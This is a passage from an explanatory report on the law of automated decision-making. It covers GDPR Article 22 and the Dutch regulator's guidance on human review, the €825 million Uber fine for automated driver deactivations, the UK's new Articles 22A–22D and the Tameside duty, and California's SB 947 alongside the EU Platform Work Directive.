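Authorities and courts have continued to apply Article 22 to credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under the article, and that a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

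### The right to an explanation

People can contest an automated decision only if they know roughly how it was made. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her as a bad risk.

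The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead show how different personal data would have changed the result.

The cosine formula behind the score would thus explain nothing to a rejected job applicant. The applicant would find it much more useful to learn that the tool found no management experience in the CV and that two years of it would have raised the score from 54 to 63. The applicant might then point out that the CV mentioned three years of management under a job title the tool had not recognised. An employer can produce this kind of explanation by changing the CV and running the tool again.

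A company can no longer flatly refuse to disclose information because it considers it a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law cannot replace that weighing with a rule that always excludes trade secrets from disclosure.

The AP began consulting on detailed advice about such explanations in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells, the draft ties their purpose to the other rights in Article 22. People should be able to check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used, ask for human intervention and challenge the decision. An explanation is inadequate for that purpose if the applicant still does not know what to dispute after reading it.

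### The Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention

*SCHUFA* leaves open how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. In July 2025, the AP published guidance on this for those who design human intervention and those who carry it out. The guidance, announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), divides the subject into the human reviewer, the technology, the process and the governance. The March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, sets out much of the reasoning.

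Under the draft, reviewers should be able to consider everything relevant, including facts the software never had. In one example, software marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the AP considers that the decision may still count as solely automated. The bank's recruiter would fail this test if the screen showed only a name, a score and a button. Reviewers also need the skill to make the decision and a general understanding of how the software reaches its results. If no one person has both, the AP suggests having a team do the review.

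The software can make it harder for even a capable reviewer to decide well. A risk score in red can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and what people see first tends to anchor their later judgement. Software can also reduce a reviewer's choices to yes or no where an official would previously have found a solution in between. The AP's most useful suggestions are that an organisation could regularly give reviewers cases to decide without the software, or mix randomly chosen people into the group that the software has selected for checks. Reviewers who see only files the software selected soon assume that each one is there for a good reason.

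The AP's discussion of process covers timing, workload and authority. The AP sets no minimum time for a review because it thinks the right amount depends on context, but it warns against daily quotas and targets. Reviewers need authority in practice as well as on paper. The draft describes a manager who gets an automated alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person. The manager may be entitled to correct the error but has never received instructions for doing so in the system. The AP also warns that reviewers may hesitate to overrule the software if their employer punishes them harshly for mistakes.

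Governance covers the organisation around the reviewer. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises this part of the final guidance as written policies, training and continuous monitoring, including how often reviewers override the software. Reviewers can also overturn correct results, so the bank would need to recheck a sample of overrides and a sample of the results that recruiters accepted to know whether review was helping.

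A company does not break the law merely by departing from the AP's guidance. The AP says in its draft that the document is not a checklist and that the circumstances of each case are decisive, so Digital Policy Alert overstates the guidance's force by writing as if it imposed requirements. PPC Land reported that respondents to the consultation asked whether the guidance would be binding or only advisory. But the AP also investigates complaints, so a company that gives its reviewers ten seconds and no means of changing the result can expect difficulty defending its review process.

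The guidance also does not explain two of Article 22's three conditions, namely when an outcome is a decision and when it affects someone significantly enough. The AP said it would work on the second.

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has had to answer the AP's questions about whether its human reviews are meaningful. In advice from October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use software to select people for checks without a specific law, if they have examined the risk of discrimination and a person then assesses the case meaningfully. The Belastingdienst later reported the AP's concern that such an assessment did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet prove that it did. In a letter of August 2025 asking for a plan, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) required that any significant consequences of selection begin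 only after meaningful human intervention. An organisation that keeps no record of what its reviewers looked at may be unable to prove that a review took place.

### What Uber did

Uber's drivers get their rides through its app, so they earn nothing from Uber while their accounts are deactivated. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings of the Dutch data protection authority (AP) about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically deactivated a driver's account temporarily if they flagged possible fraud or the driver's customer ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low.

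Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud. The software concluded that some drivers had taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare and that others had accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Both conclusions depend on the driver's intention, which location data cannot establish. A driver may leave the usual route because a road is closed or the passenger asked, and a reviewer could have found this out by contacting the driver.

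Once the AP had established these facts, the case was fairly simple under Article 22. Deactivating an account is a decision about a driver, and losing income is a significant effect. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The AP also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first.

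The AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026. For breaches of Article 22, the GDPR allows up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion and the fine came to about 1.85% of turnover. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion Meta received in 2023 for transferring European users' data to the United States.

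### Uber's defence

Uber called the fine disproportionate and disputed part of the facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The AP found that software alone had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that an appeal would test this disagreement.

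Press reports differ somewhat on Uber's position. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, wrote that the company "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did. Both versions are paraphrases, so the difference may come from the reporters' wording rather than from Uber. Uber said in a written statement, quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The AP agrees that the violations have stopped.

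Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, much of the case against it remains, because Article 22 does not require a permanent effect. A suspension of several days can seriously harm a driver who pays rent from weekly earnings. Uber would have a better argument if most suspensions lasted only an hour, because a court might then doubt that they affected drivers significantly, but the AP has published no figures on their length.

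Outsiders cannot judge whether the fine is proportionate, because the AP has not said how many drivers were involved in total, or how much of the fine relates to the automated decisions and how much to the missing information. Uber's best argument on the amount is that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, which works out to more than €6.5 million per driver. That looks excessive, but the count covers only one of the years in question and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud.

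Uber has appealed. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board noted that no court had yet given a final judgment.

### One complaint and six years of waiting

The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 171 drivers in France. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rules, one national authority has the main responsibility for a company that operates across the EU. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the AP had to lead the investigation. The CNIL helped check the evidence and examined the draft decision.

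| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | First incidents covered by the decision |
| 2020 | The Ligue complains to the CNIL |
| April 2021 | The AP starts its investigation |
| 2022 | Last incidents covered by the decision |
| December 2023 | The AP fines Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly |
| July 2024 | The AP fines Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States |
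| August 2026 | The AP fines Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions and insufficient information |

The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the date the Dutch investigation started, and the CNIL gives the year of the complaint. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers, says in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) that the drivers complained in 2019.

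A collective complaint suited this kind of breach because a single driver, who sees a blocked account and perhaps a standard message, cannot tell whether a person made the decision. Drivers who compare their experiences can see a pattern. PersonalData.IO also helped them use their right of access to obtain the data Uber held about them. The resulting file led to three fines totalling about €1.12 billion, which an individual complaint would probably not have achieved.

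Rejected job applicants would find this harder because people who applied to the same bank usually never meet, whereas drivers for one platform can find each other and often work for it for years. A trade union or campaign group would probably have to find the applicants first. Many also do not know their rights; according to PPC Land, an AP survey found that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision about them.

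A driver whose account Uber's software deactivated in 2018 waited eight years for an authority to find this unlawful, and receives none of the fine. The GDPR lets people claim compensation separately, and Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of PersonalData.IO, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action for the drivers. Newer EU rules for platform workers give drivers further rights against automated decisions but do not undo the old deactivations.

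The delay may not have saved Uber money, because the AP calculated the fine as a fraction of turnover in 2025, and Uber had grown a great deal since the violations. Uber's 2021 revenue was about $17.5 billion, so the same percentage applied to that year would have produced a fine roughly a third as large. If a company's turnover had fallen over the same period, the delay would have reduced its fine.

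Uber may not have to pay the full fine, either. It is also contesting its fines from 2023 and 2024. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced until then. A Luxembourg court, for example, sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. The announced amount is therefore a poor measure of what breaking Article 22 costs. The fines can still deter companies, because a company has to budget for the possibility of losing, and Uber changed its practice long before the AP fined it.

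Fines are also rare. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority imposed them in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. An employer would have to consider that a fine could be very large but is very unlikely.

### What the fine leaves undecided

The AP did not have to decide how much human review would have been enough, because it found none. If someone at Uber had approved each deactivation after a glance at the screen, the AP would have needed to examine how much time, information and authority that person had, and the case would have been much harder to prove.

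In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by several drivers who wanted to know how Uber had decided to deactivate them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that this review had been much more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated. The judgment helps other workers because Uber had to show that its reviewers did real work. However, it concerned a few drivers and the evidence Uber offered about them, and it did not specify how long a review must take or how often reviewers must disagree with the software.

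The fine also reveals little about the contract exception. The European Data Protection Board's summary does not mention it, and neither side had published the full decision when The Next Web reported on the fine. Uber could argue that it has to suspend suspected fraudsters at once to perform its contracts with drivers and passengers, and that nobody could review every alert within seconds. That argument is fair for the first hour of a suspension, but much weaker for low ratings, which build up over weeks and leave plenty of time for a person to review them.

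### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The contract exception was also central to a proposed change to Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR and other laws. The new Article 22 would list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. The three existing exceptions would become those conditions. The AI Act amendments of July 2026 came from a companion bill to the Omnibus and did not change Article 22.

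The more important change was to the word "necessary". Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on the contract condition even if a person could have made the decision. The Commission wanted to give companies more legal certainty, and the present wording does cause a problem. A person could make almost any decision given enough time and staff, so a very strict reading of "necessary" makes the exception almost useless.

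Digital rights groups objected that the change would leave the necessity condition with little content. At the bank with 80 applicants, a recruiter spending ten minutes on each CV could read them all in about two working days, so the bank can hardly claim today that it needs software to reject people. Under the proposed text, it could say that choosing whom to hire is necessary for a contract and that it doesn't matter whether a recruiter is available, which would bring "necessary" close to meaning "convenient". Critics also disliked the loss of the word "right". This matters less in law, because the Court of Justice already reads the article as a prohibition, but a list of permitted uses might encourage judges to interpret the limits more loosely.

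Supporters could reply that applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards, and the earlier invented example of requested reviews partly supports them. Loosening the rule that applies before the decision would be reasonable if companies had to tell every rejected applicant clearly about the review and make it easy to request, but the proposal did not set that condition.

PPC Land comments that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new text. Uber would have found it easier to justify automatic suspensions as necessary for its contracts. But it might have lost anyway, because it would still have had to inform drivers and give them a way to get human intervention, and PersonalData.IO says that Uber deactivated drivers without warning or any chance to appeal.

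Drafts in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, have since removed the change to Article 22. The change is now less likely to survive, but the Council and the European Parliament must agree on one text and could restore some of the Commission's wording. In August 2026, PPC Land still described the underlying law as in flux. The existing Article 22 continues to apply in the EU until a new text takes effect. The United Kingdom has already replaced its own version with a more permissive rule.

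### Automated recruitment in 2027

The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. Each year the Board picks one topic, and national authorities that want to take part examine it in their own countries. They may send organisations a questionnaire, open formal investigations, or both. The Board then combines their findings.

The choice fits what the authorities are seeing. The Dutch report *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) finds that AI use in recruitment is growing strongly among both employers and applicants. Employers use it for tasks ranging from writing job advertisements to holding video interviews with virtual recruiters, while applicants use generative AI to improve their letters and CVs. As more applications arrive and more of them read well, employers have a stronger reason to let software reject people.

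A coordinated action also does not depend on a complaint, which is its main advantage over the procedure in the Uber case. Rejected applicants do not have to discover that software scored them or find 170 others to complain with. Under the GDPR, an authority can already ask an employer how many applications each recruiter handles, how long the reviews take and how often recruiters overrule the score, without waiting for the AI Act's rules on hiring tools. Employers can describe their review process in flattering terms when they answer a questionnaire. Time stamps from the software would be more reliable, and authorities have the power to demand them.

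## The United Kingdom: automated decisions allowed with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including Article 22's restriction on solely automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions about people without first qualifying for an exception, if they provide four safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as calling this a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

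In the EU, the bank with 80 job applicants would struggle to show that it needs software to reject people. A British bank no longer has to show this. It still needs a lawful basis for using the applicants' data, but its legitimate interest in filling the post can serve as that basis unless the applicants' interests outweigh it. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change does not apply to earlier decisions. The old article therefore still governs a rejection from January 2026.

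### Where the old prohibition survives

Article 22B still prohibits solely automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or trade union membership, with two exceptions. Such a decision is allowed if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

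The conditions for using sensitive data could affect hiring more than employers expect. A CV may mention that the applicant chairs a union branch or took a year off for cancer treatment. If those details influence the score, the employer will struggle to meet either condition, since applicants can rarely consent freely and filling a vacancy is not normally a matter of substantial public interest. The safest course is to remove such details before the tool scores anyone.

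The Act also bars solely automated decisions that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", meaning one of a list of pre-approved purposes for which an organisation does not have to weigh the effect on people.

The separate rules for police forces cover only decisions with adverse effects. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The intelligence services have a much looser test, under which a decision counts as automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the outcome. An opportunity that nobody ever uses might therefore be enough to avoid the rules.

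### The four safeguards

Article 22C lists the safeguards in a few lines. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains what the regulator expects of each.

- **Information.** The organisation must tell people about the decision and explain how it reached it in their case. Repeating a general privacy notice is not enough.
- **Representations.** People must be able to give their point of view and supply facts that the organisation missed.
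- **Human intervention.** On request, a qualified person with authority to change the decision must review it, considering both the original data and anything new.
- **Contest.** People must be able to challenge the decision and must know how to do so.

The organisation has one month to act on a request, or three if the request is complex. The ICO advises organisations to track the results of reviews, because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system.

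The British change is easier to defend than the European Commission's attempt to loosen Article 22, because the first safeguard requires the British bank to tell applicants that software rejected them. But the reviewer works for the same bank, and an applicant who contests the decision has no right to an outside review of its merits. The applicant can complain to the ICO, which can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

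### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful". It only requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives most of the detail on human involvement. The person involved should review the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. This applies to every case, so an employer that checks one rejection in twenty has still made the other nineteen by software alone. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement.

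Under these criteria, a recruiter who clicks "reject" without reading would not count as meaningfully involved. The criteria are less demanding in one respect than the Dutch guidance, under which reviewers should be able to consider facts that the software never had. In an ICO example about an employee's repeated lateness, a manager who reviews the clocking-in data before issuing a warning is meaningfully involved, without being required to ask why the employee was late.

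The ICO also does not consider that a system has made a decision when it merely applies a rule that a person set in advance, as when a shop's system refuses a type of payment card. A bank that automatically turned away applicants who lacked a legally required licence could use this argument. It would not work for the CV score, because that score evaluates the applicant.

This guidance on the current law is still a draft, which the ICO published on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version, written for the old law, available until the new one is final. Arnold & Porter expected the final text in the summer, but the ICO's guidance timetable, *Technology*, gives winter 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. A statutory code of practice should follow in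 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, so employers should find it harder to dismiss the criteria as the regulator's opinion.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations deciding that certain kinds of case do, or do not, count as having meaningful human involvement. They can also add to the four safeguards in Article 22C, but cannot amend that article to remove any. The power over the definition matters more, because a regulation that treated a brief check as meaningful involvement would take decisions checked that way outside Article 22C. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations but cannot amend them.

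### When an official signs

The safeguards in Article 22C, which include an explanation and a review, apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A person rejected by an official who read a risk score therefore has no right to either under Article 22C, even if the official would have accepted them without the score.

*Humans in the Loop*, by LOTI, an organisation that works with London councils on technology, describes a growing trend for councils to name an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for an AI system. In theory, this officer catches the system's errors and also keeps the council's decisions from counting as fully automated. Catching errors is harder than avoiding that classification, given the experimental evidence on how often reviewers miss them.

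However, the incentive to add a token reviewer is probably weaker in the UK than in the EU. Involving a recruiter lets an EU employer avoid a prohibition, but it usually saves a British employer only the work of sending explanations and handling requests. The incentive is as strong as before for decisions based on sensitive data.

### The *Tameside* duty

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule already covers part of this gap. UK public bodies must make reasonable inquiries before making a decision, and Huq thinks this includes inquiries about any AI system that materially influences it.

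The duty comes from a dispute in the 1970s over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to abandon a plan to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education minister doubted that the council could organise the selection in time, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the plan. The case reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them, so he had not informed himself adequately.

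Later judgments limit the duty. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the public body itself decides how far to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if more inquiry would have been sensible. But the Court of Appeal held in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

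The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests that courts examine decisions more closely when AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt. To decide rationally, an official who relies heavily on a recommendation may need to know more about the system's suitability and reliability, even though the court's test stays the same.

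### One visa refusal

Suppose a woman in Nairobi applies for a visa to spend three weeks with her sister in Leeds. Software at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, rates her application "high risk". An official reads her bank statements and a letter from her employer and finds the case borderline. Because of the rating, he is not satisfied that she would leave at the end of her visit, and he refuses the visa.

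She has none of the four safeguards because the official considered her case. She would have had all of them if the software had refused her automatically, or if the official had approved its output without reviewing it.

Lord Diplock first asks whether the official asked himself the right question, which here was whether this woman would go home. If the developers trained the software on past refusals, the rating predicts what earlier officials would have done rather than whether she would go home. An official who does not know this could easily treat those officials' habits as evidence about her.

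The other question is whether he had the information he needed. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 applicants would overstay. The software flags 160 of them, but it also flags 980 of the 9,800 who would leave on time. Of the 1,140 people rated "high risk", only 14% would overstay:

160 / (160 + 980) ≈ 0.14

The rating is still informative because a flagged applicant is seven times as likely to overstay as the average one. But an official who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably overstay" is badly wrong, and one sentence beside the rating could correct him. Under Huq's argument, a court could find the refusal irrational because the official lacked that information. The argument would be much weaker if the bank statements alone would have led to a refusal.

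### Cost, proof and private firms

The duty need not be expensive for a large department. The Home Office could test the software once and give every official a page on what the rating predicts and how often it is wrong. The error figures would be estimates, since nobody can observe whether a person refused a visa would have overstayed. A small council that rents its software would find this harder, especially if the supplier treated its test results as a trade secret. The council could refuse to rent a tool without those results, but a court might accept that a small body had done enough by relying on the supplier's assurances.

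Cost is a bigger obstacle for the applicant. Someone refused a visitor visa generally has no right of appeal except on human rights grounds, so she would have to ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful (judicial review). The case can easily cost more than the trip. If she won, the court would normally send the decision back to the Home Office, which could consider the rating properly and refuse her again.

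The applicant would also have to prove that no reasonable authority would have considered the official's information sufficient, whereas in the Amsterdam litigation Uber had to show that its reviewers did real work. She may not know that there was a rating, because Article 22C does not require anyone to tell her. She can request her personal data, and the Home Office must be candid with the court once a case is under way, but she needs some reason to make the request or bring the case. Campaigners can supply part of the evidence. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* covers an October 2026 report that alleges "errors, inaccuracies and Home Office incompetence" in the use of AI in asylum cases.

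Huq is proposing how courts should apply *Tameside*, and the courts may not agree. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* also identified principles of administrative law that could address over-reliance on software, but noted that courts had not yet applied them. Huq's argument looks strongest against an authority that knows nothing about its own system. An authority that has made some inquiries, even poor ones, can rely on *Plantagenet Alliance*.

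The *Tameside* duty does not apply to private firms' ordinary decisions. A job applicant whom a bank's recruiter rejects because of a misleading score has to rely on discrimination law or the general data protection rules, such as those on fairness and accuracy. After contacting more than 30 employers, the ICO found that they often relied solely on automated hiring tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Arnold & Porter add that several did not realise or did not acknowledge that they were making solely automated decisions. Those employers owe their applicants the safeguards now. If they respond by giving recruiters a real role, applicants will lose the safeguards but gain a person's attention, which may or may not leave them better off.

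### The dispute over the change

PPC Land's *UK modernizes data protection with new automated decision framework* presents the Act as keeping existing protections while letting organisations work more efficiently. A lender can grant or refuse a small loan in seconds without arguing about whether a person could have made the decision, and the customer can still ask for a person to review it. This approach is reasonable for decisions that are easy to reverse, but less convincing for hiring, because the employer may have hired someone else by the time a reviewer finds the mistake.

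Critics object that the Act replaces an automatic protection with rights that people must exercise themselves. Computer Weekly reports that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making". This overstates the loss for people who challenge a decision, since they keep most of the protection they had, but it is closer to the truth for people who never do.

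A system that depends on individual challenges also needs a regulator that follows them up. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported that critics were threatening the ICO with legal action, accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints. If they are right, the maximum fine will not deter many employers.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a broader law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it calls the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused" and recommends an AI Bill and a dedicated regulator. It also objects that technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The visa case is an example. UK data protection law has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and the software's developer has no specific duty to show the official what the rating means. The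 government had two months to reply to the September report, but the deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

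## Dismissal by algorithm: California's No Robo Bosses Act and the EU Platform Work Directive

UK data protection law now lets employers leave a dismissal to software if they provide the four safeguards. The California and EU laws require a person to be involved before the dismissal takes effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

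In a hypothetical case, a courier delivers groceries for an app-based company whose software tracks her phone and adds up the time she stands still during her shifts. One week it counts 95 minutes, well over the limit, and recommends dismissing her. She was standing still because one supermarket kept handing over its orders late, which the software does not record. A manager looks at the recommendation and agrees, and she loses her job.

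### Who is protected

The two laws protect different groups. According to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the Californian Act protects employees of companies and public bodies, but not independent contractors. Proposition 22, which Californian voters approved, treats app-based drivers as contractors, so SB 947 would help the courier only if the company employed her. It would not protect a Californian driver whose account Uber's software deactivated, as in the case behind the Dutch fine.

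The Directive's rules on automated decisions protect the courier whether she is employed or self-employed, but only because she works through a platform. If software recommended dismissing a supermarket cashier in the EU, the cashier would have to rely on the GDPR, national employment law and, from December 2027, the AI Act.

### What SB 947 requires

The Act defines an automated decision system broadly enough to include the courier's idle-time counter. Any process derived from data analytics, statistics or AI qualifies if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other US state has such a ban.

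An employer that relies "primarily" on the system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other relevant supporting information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

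The Act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". The company could say that it dismissed the courier mainly because of customer complaints and that the idle time only confirmed its view. It would then owe her neither corroboration nor a notice. To make this harder, the Act shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone has shown that it used such a system for the decision. The employer must then prove that it did not primarily rely on the system, or that it followed the rules. A drafting error leaves dismissal out of this clause, which applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". "Deactivation" is left over from an earlier draft. A court would probably treat the omission as a slip, but an employer's lawyer will surely raise it.

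When the employer tells the courier she is being dismissed, it must give her a separate written notice. The notice states that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. It also tells her whom she can contact and that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. It does not have to include the reason for her dismissal. She can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data, which would presumably reveal the 95 minutes.

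Even if the manager rejects the flag, the courier could still be dismissed, because Californian employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. The Act only stops them from using the faulty output.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act, which gives workers no right to sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a critical essay, reports that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. If a Californian employer dismissed as many without corroboration, and each dismissal counted as one violation, the penalties would total $150,000. A civil action can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which may worry a large employer more.

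### How the bill became narrower

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he objected to notification requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and to a ban on using customer ratings as the main input for employment decisions.

SB 947 dropped that ban, along with the duties to tell workers about the software in advance and to notify job applicants, so the courier may not learn that the company was counting her idle time until it dismisses her. SB 947 was stricter than SB 7 in one respect, because it added the rule against using an output that nobody could corroborate.

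Legislators then weakened SB 947 itself. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) marks what they removed after the committee considered the bill in June.

| | Bill in June 2026 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation of accounts | Discipline and dismissal |
| The reviewer's task | Conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other information |
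| What the worker can obtain | A copy of 12 months of data, the system's output, the supporting evidence, the vendor's name and any impact assessments | A description of the worker's own data |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued for "independent corroboration" in a joint letter with other supporters. The letter cited a 2025 survey by the company ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. After the signing, the federation still declared victory. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new workplace laws a "breakthrough moment" but said much more remained to be done, as Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor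 laws in the US*.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups accepted that dismissing people solely because of a tool's output was a legitimate concern, but argued that the bill went far beyond such cases, regulated low-risk tools, and exposed even small employers to costly litigation. They also feared it would discourage tools that can reduce bias. Local governments said that nobody had shown them examples of misuse by public employers, whose staff can often already appeal under union contracts. The amendments met several of these objections, particularly on contractors and access to data, but the Chamber still opposed the final bill, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

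### What the Directive requires

Article 10 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for decisions necessary for a contract. It also has no exception for brief suspensions, so it would weaken part of Uber's defence.

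Under the Directive, platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems and evaluate their effects. This goes further than Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires competent overseers but not a sufficient number of them. The Directive also requires overseers to have the training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing their job.

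That protection matters to the courier because her manager may have targets too, and a manager who overruled half of the idle-time flags might reasonably worry about the next performance review. SB 947 protects employees who use their rights under the Act or help enforce it, but it does not expressly protect a manager who refuses to corroborate a flag. The Directive's protection will still be hard to use, since a platform can pass over an inconvenient overseer for promotion without saying why.

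The platform must give the courier written reasons by the day her dismissal takes effect. She can discuss the facts with a contact person and request a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. The platform reviews its own decision, but she can at least mention the late supermarket orders.

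Data protection authorities enforce these rules as far as they concern data protection, and can impose fines as high as those for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Four countries on time

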